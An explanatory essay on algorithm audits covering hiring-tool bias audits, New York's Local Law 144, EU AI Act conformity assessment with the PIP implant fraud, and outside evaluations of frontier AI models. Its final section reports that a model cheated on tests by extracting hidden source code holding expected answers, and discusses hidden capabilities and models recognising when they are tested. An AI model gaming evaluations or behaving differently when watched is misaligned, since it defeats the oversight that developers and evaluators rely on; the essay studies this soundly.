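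The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had stated. Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before seeing the findings, so it couldn't withhold money over a bad result, though, as in Gujarat, an auditor might still hope for future business. The auditors could publish whatever they found after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Pymetrics could read drafts, but the auditors had the final say over the text. The contract and budget are online at Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for a competitor.

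Two details slightly weaken the case that the audit was independent. At the company's request, the public copy of the final report leaves out a section on how pymetrics trained its models. Four pymetrics employees also co-wrote the published paper, which states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

### What the audit left out

The contract also excluded some questions from the audit, including whether the four-fifths rule was the right standard. The auditors agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender, because the EEOC didn't treat these as protected groups. Checking race and gender only separately can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a test selects 45 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 38 Black women. The impact ratio is 0.93 for both women and Black applicants, but it is 0.76 for Black women compared with the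 most-selected group. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in looking at combined groups but might have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard that isn't in the regulations.

The auditors, who were computer scientists, didn't investigate whether the games predict job performance because they considered this beyond their expertise. For applicants this is a large omission, since an employer who chose people by tossing a coin would normally satisfy the four-fifths rule too. The company showed the team a confidential presentation on its validation studies, and the team urged it to publish the results.

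The audit also excluded the company's yearly checks on models already in use. This omission matters because the auditors couldn't confirm that the bias group resembled the people who would later apply for a particular job. If the two groups differed, a model could pass the test and still disadvantage real applicants.

Other researchers have since studied real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company supplied the data but could not edit or veto the study. About 40% of applicants had stated their race.

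| Group | Share recommended, all jobs together | Impact ratio, all jobs together | Share of positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Across all jobs combined, every group's ratio is well above 0.8, as pymetrics had also found in its own analysis. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. The last column does this, counting only gaps that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing so many positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. The affected positions were popular, drawing about a quarter of all applications from Black candidates. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended as often as the most-selected group, about 11,500 more of their applications would have gone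 forward. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

These results are consistent with the 2020 audit, which found that pymetrics ran its test as described. That may well have been true of every model in the later study. The most likely explanation for the results is that real applicants for a job differed from the bias group, as the auditors had worried they might. Some clients also had customised models, which the audit didn't cover. The company said it replaced any model that failed its yearly checks, so it may eventually have corrected some of these problems. But an employer who read that pymetrics had passed an independent audit could easily have concluded that its own model was fair to its own applicants, which nobody had checked.

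The later study also found a harm that no audit of a single employer's tool could reveal. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so several employers could judge an applicant on the same results. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. These people weren't necessarily bad candidates for every job. When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52.

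### How HireVue described its audit

HireVue, which sells software for video interviews and job assessments, also commissioned an audit in 2020. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The audit covered only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments to score and rank recent graduates and other early-career candidates on qualities like teamwork and adaptability.

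ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes a very different method from the one at pymetrics. The auditors asked people affected by HireVue's software how it could fail them, speaking to the company's staff, a client, an academic, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They then worked with HireVue to rank the concerns and plan a response to each. The report describes reviewing HireVue's documents but not its source code.

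The conversations led to at least one useful discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse. HireVue found that the software set aside answers from some ethnic groups more often, mainly because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". The company changed the software to score these answers automatically, which closed the gap. An auditor who only calculated impact ratios would probably have missed the problem, since it arose before the software gave a score. But ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of the changes and didn't check them.

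ORCAA wrote that this "was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". For example, it had not examined assessments that HireVue customised for particular clients. HireVue's (2021) announcement gave a broader impression. Under a headline about leading the industry in ethical AI, it quoted the finding that the "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but inserted the company's name before "assessments". ORCAA's sentence begins "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones, so the change made a finding about one product look like a finding about all of them.

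HireVue had also stopped building models that analyse candidates' faces. According to ORCAA's report, HireVue began phasing out this feature before the audit, although the headline of Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) linked the change to the audit.

An article that Low (2021) reposted criticised HireVue's use of the report, noting that ORCAA had proposed wider examinations and speculating that O'Neil was unhappy with how the company was presenting her work. More broadly, it argued that an audit involves countless subjective choices, any of which can tip the result in favour of a paying client. This is a fair concern, but ORCAA stated the limits of its audit quite openly in the report, and the problem was HireVue's summary of it. Auditors can correct such a summary if they have a right to publish and comment freely, like the one in the pymetrics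 contract.

Both companies called their exercise an audit, though one team had tried to break the software and the other had mainly interviewed people about it. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), HireVue's former chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the field had no common vocabulary. By then New York City had passed a law that would give "bias audit" a narrow legal definition.

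### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two delays. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no other government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer may not use a covered tool to make hiring or promotion decisions in New York City unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. An auditor is independent if it has no financial interest in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor.

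For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The law requires this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the pymetrics audit left out. The law doesn't cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

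Many tools give a score instead of a decision. For these, the auditor calculates a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. But employers rarely interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a test, their scores follow ordinary bell curves, and 270 of the men and 230 of the women score above the median. The scoring rates are 54% and 46%, so the published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. If the employer interviews only the top 100, that group might include 59 men and 41 women, a ratio of 0.69.

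The law has no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law's drafters expected publicity to discourage biased tools, because job seekers could avoid employers that used them and vendors would want better figures. That assumes applicants can find the audit, understand it and are free to apply elsewhere.

### Whose data?

As written, the law requires an audit before an employer uses a hiring tool. But an auditor normally needs records of how real applicants fared, and an employer that hasn't started using the tool has none. The city's rules provide two solutions to this problem.

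One option is to pool data from other employers that use the same tool, but pooling can hide discrimination completely. Suppose one employer's version of a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The first has a ratio of 0.6 for women, and the second has a ratio of 0.6 for men. Together they select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.0. The pymetrics data show that this problem occurs in practice. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to merge data across positions and employers, and they recommend calculating the ratio for each position.

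When there aren't enough real records, the auditor may use test data instead, and the rules give auditors wide discretion in doing so. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and comparing every audit they could locate from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, by 11 auditors. Three-quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the rest used. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Pfizer, the retailer Burlington and the bank Citizens seemed to contain some identical results, probably because they relied on the same analysis, so applicants could have learned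 little from JetBlue's report about how JetBlue itself treats them.

Missing information was a more common problem: 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 Black applicants and half of every other group, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. The published ratio is 1.0. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 50/150 and the ratio 0.67. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.33. Calculating limits this way, Gerchick and colleagues found that the true ratio could be below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

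An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it can't be above 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that was, evidently because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which examines the law as a case study, notes that the rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because the law binds employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors. An auditor hired by the employer usually can't see the vendor's code or training data, which the pymetrics auditors had relied on.

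Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in 13 early published reports were above 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they studied. These findings can both be true because the early reports contained about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% of ratios are low, many reports will contain one. Employers may also be more willing to publish audits with good results.

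### Which tools count

The city's rules cover software based on machine learning or similar techniques only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. This means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

A hiring tool is covered if an employer gives its test score 40% of the weight and an interview and a CV 30% each. If the employer then raises the interview to 40% and lowers the CV to 20%, the tool is no longer covered, even though the test's weight has not changed. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

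Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and studied the public comments on the draft rules, and they attribute the narrow definition partly to industry lobbying. According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of that study, auditors also worried that the vague rules would let bad actors choose data that made their tools look good while technically complying.

### Why a missing audit isn't proof of a violation

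In the first months of enforcement, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13, about 3%. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether the other 95% without audit reports were breaking the law.

Some of the other 373 employers may not need an audit, because they use no automated tool or use one that falls outside the definition. Others may have posted an audit somewhere the students didn't think to look, or sent their notices to candidates by email, which the law allows. Still others may never have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have kept a bad result private. These employers would be breaking the law if they were using a covered tool.

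The public can't tell these employers apart. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. They conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to observe.

Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs much more. An employer's lawyer might therefore sensibly advise it to give the tool a little less weight to avoid the audit. This practice would be easier to detect if employers had to report every automated hiring tool to the city, including those they consider exempt.

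### Enforcement since 2023

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, but mostly waits for complaints. Applicants have difficulty making them because they often can't tell whether an employer used a tool or whether the law covered it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints at the time of their study, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action in 2025.

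The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one.

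These are possible violations, and one company could account for several, so they don't give a violation rate. But they suggest that some of the silence Wright and colleagues encountered was unlawful, and they show that an official who looks properly can find problems without waiting for an applicant to complain.

The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI has an interest in stricter enforcement because it produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DLA Piper, a law firm, told employers in January 2026 that they might face tougher enforcement.

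Better enforcement would probably lead to more published audits, but they would have the same weaknesses unless the city also changed its rules on data and coverage. In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues reported that the city's guidance still didn't distinguish between a tool's overall impact ratio and its ratio for each position. They also noted growing uncertainty about federal law. In 2025 President Trump issued an executive order attacking the principle that an employer can be liable for a practice that unintentionally disadvantages a group, and the order's effect on employment cases was still unclear. The New York law makes the numbers public but relies on others to act on them, so if federal regulators lose interest in low impact ratios, employers will have even less reason to fix the tools that produce them.

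## The EU AI Act's checks before sale, and the breast implants that passed such checks

New York employers can keep using a hiring tool even if it does badly in its audit. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will be stricter. Before selling such a tool, a company will have to show that it meets the Act's requirements. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and the company will usually carry it out itself. For some systems it must involve a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that an EU country has authorised to check products. Makers of lifts and medical devices have worked with notified bodies for decades. One of those bodies kept approving the quality system of a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

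### One hiring tool's route to market

Suppose a company (the "provider") wants to sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Hiring appears in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A provider can exempt a system on the list if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. The provider can't exempt software that profiles people, as a ranking tool does. Providers must register the systems they exempt, whereas New York has no such register. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

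The provider first works out how the software could harm applicants and reduces those risks. For instance, it might find that the software marks people down for career breaks, which would hurt mothers in particular.

Providers must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must check them for bias. To find racial bias, they need data on people's race, which European privacy law protects. The Omnibus lets providers use such protected data to detect and correct bias if no other data, including artificial data, would work, and requires them to delete it afterwards. This could reduce the gaps in race data that made so many New York audits unreliable, as long as applicants are willing to state their race.

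The provider then writes a technical file covering the design, data, tests and known limits, along with instructions for employers. The software must keep logs, and a recruiter must be able to understand its rankings well enough to overrule them. The provider also chooses measures of accuracy, resistance to errors and security in advance, and tests the software against them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number, and it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so the provider has a lot of freedom to set its own pass mark.

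The provider then assesses its own work, following the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. It checks that its quality management system (its written procedures for matters such as design, testing and complaints) meets the Act's requirements. It uses the technical file to judge whether the software also meets them, and confirms that the development process matches the file.

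If the check finds no problems, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim that the software meets the Act's requirements. It then adds the CE marking, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles, and registers the software in an EU database. The public can read the declaration and the instructions there, but not the technical file or the test results. A rejected applicant in Paris may therefore learn less about a tool's bias than one in New York, who can look for the impact ratios. Authorities can later demand the technical file, take the software off the market and impose fines.

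### When a provider needs an outside assessor

The rules on who carries out the assessment are in the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of which the Omnibus has replaced. Together they give four main routes:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits and most other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Systems that identify people remotely, sort them by biometric traits or recognise emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body |
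| The same biometric systems, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | As above, but a public authority takes the notified body's place |
| Medical devices, lifts and other products under existing EU safety laws | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The first row covers systems like those in Michigan and Amsterdam. Amsterdam built Smart Check for its own use, so under the Act the city would count as the provider and would assess itself, which is roughly what it did anyway. But the Act's data requirements might have drawn attention to how unrepresentative its past investigations were.

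Whether a biometric system needs an outside check depends on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system does not comply. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted licensing to place the burden of proof on the developer, but these standards return some of it to the regulator. They also let biometric providers avoid a notified body, so each completed standard could mean fewer independent checks. That is reasonable where a standard is precise enough for any competent engineer to get the same result, but much less reassuring where it leaves the provider to decide how much bias is acceptable.

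Product makers may also be able to assess their own products. The Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the law on its product allows self-assessment under harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose this, but only if it also applies standards that cover all the Act's technical requirements for AI.

A notified body reviews the provider's quality system and technical file. It can examine the training data and run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. It can get access to the model only when other methods have failed and it has given reasons. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors.

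The Omnibus changes this for systems under the EU's AI Office, such as an emotion recognition tool that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission will be responsible for it and delegate the work to a notified body. The provider still pays that body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the job immediately if the work is poor. The provider can therefore no longer shop for a lenient assessor, although the Omnibus doesn't add the routine re-measurement that Gujarat's reform relied on.

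The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

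If the provider of the hiring tool starts selling it to help employers choose whom to make redundant, the tool needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. Replacing the underlying language model probably also requires one, because it could change which applicants the tool favours. A new colour scheme does not require one. Monthly retraining on recent CVs need not either, as long as the provider described the retraining and its effect on performance in the original file.

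This sensibly avoids a full assessment after every update, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. Pymetrics, which trained a new model for each job, could presumably have described that process once and then released hundreds of models under the same assessment. The provider is also the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and outsiders may never hear about it.

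An employer that substantially modifies the tool becomes its provider and takes over these duties. Under the Omnibus, the original company must then supply documentation, warn of known failures and give the employer technical access for testing.

### The new timetable

Most of the rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them that July, explaining that the standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late.

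| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus takes effect, and qualified notified bodies for other products may assess AI in those products |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard becomes usable |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules start to apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for those existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
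| 2 August 2028 | The rules start to apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are meant for public authorities. This gives companies a reason to release early. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain in use for years without any assessment, while a competitor's identical tool launched a month later would need one.

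The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations writing them, announced the first, on quality management systems, in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable in October after the Commission published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Companies already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can't rely on that alone, because the Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions different from the Act's.

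The new standard doesn't cover the technical requirements that matter for the biometric exemption, so CEN-CENELEC's claim that it "changes everything" is hard to accept. Unless the other standards arrive by December 2027, all providers of those biometric systems will need an outside assessor.

To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation will go into the next version. A flaw that critics correctly identify could therefore remain in the first edition. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around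 development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Omnibus is also meant to make notified bodies available sooner. For example, a body that already checks medical devices can submit a single application covering both the AI Act and the device rules, where the device rules allow it. In the meantime, it may assess AI in those devices if authorities have already examined its independence and competence.

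### How PIP deceived its inspectors

Jean-Claude Mas founded Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a maker of breast implants, in southern France in 1991. In 1997 PIP hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland had to check PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and testing implants. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine a file on the design of PIP's implants.

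PIP's documents named an approved medical silicone gel, but for years most of its implants contained a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. The EU Court of Justice's judgment in Schmitt (case C-219/15) records that TÜV Rheinland visited the plant eight times between November 1998 and November 2006 and announced every visit in advance. Mas later told police that he had ordered his staff to deceive the inspectors. Before each visit, employees hid the industrial ingredients and the paperwork that mentioned them.

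Surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French regulator found the unapproved silicone. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. An EU scientific committee later concluded that these implants ruptured sooner and more often than others, but found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than other ruptured silicone implants.

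TÜV Rheinland checked documents that PIP had written, at a factory that PIP had prepared for the visit. Two simple checks could have exposed the fraud. One was to compare PIP's purchases of approved gel with its sales of implants. If a company buys enough gel for 10,000 implants and sells 40,000, the other 30,000 must contain something else. But according to the judgment, TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records.

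The other was to buy some implants and test them. If three in four contained industrial gel, testing two at random would have had a 94% chance of catching at least one bad implant. TÜV Rheinland never had the implants tested either.

An AI provider could cheat in much the same way by giving the notified body a different version of its model from the one customers use. An assessor could guard against this by signing up as an ordinary customer and repeating some of the tests.

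### Who had to pay?

PIP went bankrupt, and its insurance covered only women who had their surgery in France. Many women therefore sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German who had received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

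Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the EU court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take every step necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that their role was to protect patients, but that when patients could claim damages was a matter for each country's law.

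This ruling gives notified bodies an incentive to ask few questions. They have to investigate thoroughly once they have grounds for suspicion, and they are less likely to find such grounds if they ask little. A manufacturer that hides evidence well also protects its notified body, which then has less reason to be suspicious.

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017 because the German courts saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had reason to be suspicious. In another PIP case in 2020, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

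French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found that it was and ordered it to pay more than 1,600 women an initial €3,000 each. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women.

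Women with the same implants, approved by the same company, could therefore win in one country and lose in another. The AI Act requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't give people harmed by a certified system a right to sue the certifier, so whether they can sue will again depend on national law.

### What the 2017 medical device rules changed

The EU adopted new medical device rules in 2017, and they took effect in 2021. They required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples from the production line or the market. PIP's fraud lasted long enough that the company would have faced at least one such visit. The rules also discouraged anyone from leading audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years. Manufacturers had to have enough financial cover for possible claims. National authorities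 and the Commission began to examine notified bodies jointly, and panels of independent experts reviewed the evidence for some of the riskiest implants.

These changes directly address how PIP cheated. But manufacturers still chose and paid their notified bodies, so the bodies remained under commercial pressure. The stricter requirements also left Europe with too few qualified bodies. In 2023 the EU gave some older devices until the end of 2028 to comply, partly because it feared that hospitals would run short of devices. A shortage of qualified bodies could easily arise with AI too.

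The AI Act reflects only some of these lessons. It requires notified bodies to audit a provider's quality system periodically and lets them run further tests, but it doesn't require unannounced visits. Notified bodies will make such visits for AI in a medical device because the device rules require them, but they may not for a stand-alone emotion recognition system. Public authorities can inspect providers without warning, but would normally do so only after the system is on sale.

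### Should public bodies do the auditing?

The PIP case seems to support having the state do all the checks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, inspected PIP's factory in 2000. It found serious manufacturing problems with a different product, implants filled with salt water, and sent the company a warning letter. Unlike TÜV Rheinland, the FDA didn't depend on PIP for fees or repeat business.

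There is still a good case for private certifiers. They can hire specialists faster than a government can, and expand when demand grows. They also have money and insurance, so victims may recover some compensation from them, whereas the officials responsible for Michigan's false fraud accusations never had to face a jury. Public regulators aren't always vigilant either, as France's didn't discover the industrial silicone in the implants until 2010.

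*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly American, to work out which kind of auditor suits which job. The regimes include those for aircraft safety, radio devices, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The paper scores each industry on factors such as how severe and uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. Some of the measures are rough, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for how rare the auditors' skills are.

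Public bodies do more of the auditing where risks are serious and a few companies dominate the market. At nuclear plants, government inspectors help collect the cybersecurity evidence and judge it themselves. Radio devices are too numerous and varied for inspectors to do this, and they do less damage when they fail, so private firms do most of the auditing.

Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues advise governments to first ask how critical an audit is. If the possible harm is great and the tests are new or require sensitive information, the government should use a public body or an auditor appointed by one. If the risks are well understood and the tests are standard, a company can choose its own auditor. The government should then consider how many audits it needs and who has the skills to do them.

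For the most advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in critical-risk tests that require access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could audit company governance, most security measures and performance on standard tests.

The main weakness of this argument is that Stein and colleagues describe how governments divide the work but don't measure whether the audits succeed. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor fits the type of risk, and acknowledge that their cases don't prove it. They also report no major differences between the American regimes and their European counterparts. Medical devices seem to be an exception, since the FDA itself approves the riskiest ones while Europe relies on notified bodies. By Stein and colleagues' own test, an implant that surgeons put into hundreds of thousands of people seems to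 call for a public or publicly appointed auditor, but Europe used one that the manufacturer had selected.

Having a public body appoint the auditor may be the most practical compromise, because it keeps private expertise but takes the choice away from the company being audited. The Omnibus moves in this direction for systems under the AI Office. The Commission will still need staff who can recognise a bad assessment. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU could need hundreds of audit staff, with up to a dozen people investigating a single threat. They based this on an American industry worth $25 billion a year in 2024, and the industry has grown since. The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but doesn't specify a budget or headcount.

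## Outside reviews of frontier AI companies

The EU's checks before sale apply to AI used for particular purposes, such as hiring. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, do not need a notified body's approval before release. So far, developers have mostly decided for themselves which outsiders may test a model, for how long and on what terms.

A few organisations do most of this testing. METR measures how well models carry out long, difficult tasks on their own, especially AI research. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers or users. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking. All four rely on voluntary agreements for early access, which don't let them stop a release.

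### Ten days with a new model

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5.5 model on September 22, 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists METR among the outside evaluators that had tested the model. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access through an API, which lets software send a model questions and read its answers. It gave the model five tasks. One, based on a public competition, was to find ways to train a small language model faster.

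METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. This matters because a developer whose models do most of its research could produce a far more dangerous successor before anyone has prepared for it. METR didn't check whether Anthropic had followed its own safety policy, or assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend. A customer who reads only that METR tested Opus 5.5 could easily assume it had done both.

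Anthropic didn't pay for the review. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic could then edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. METR's approval gives readers some protection, though they can't see what Anthropic changed.

Ten days isn't long, so METR also uses the developer's own evidence. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, another 2026 model, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic and earlier research, which it supplemented with its own tests. The material included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

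Testers may also see a different version of a model from the one the public gets. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, almost seven weeks before they were published. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Those conclusions may not all hold for the finished model.

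In June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave METR more access for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a second "railfree" version and the model's unedited written reasoning (METR, 2026). In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

They approved the unflattering result that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's main measurement therefore depended heavily on how it treated these attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup, although it cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. Within two weeks, OpenAI was running agents based on this model in a test that went badly wrong.

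### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can also examine a developer's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, "Model 2", that it used only internally. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's previous report rated this risk "very low".

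Anthropic supports the conclusion with eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. The next three concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm would follow, both for problems Anthropic knows about and for those it may have missed. The fifth and sixth are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" if a model had a hidden flaw that affected its behaviour everywhere. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

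Anthropic concludes that a severe hidden flaw of this pervasive kind is "very unlikely" by combining four weaker lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, its analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each line of evidence alone makes such a flaw only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Combining evidence like this is legitimate if the lines of evidence are independent. For example, suppose the odds of a hidden flaw start at 1 to 1 and each of four lines cuts them to a third. The final odds are 1 to 81, or a chance of about 1.2%. But if all four lines assume that models behave the same whether or not they are being tested, an error in that assumption could undermine all of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

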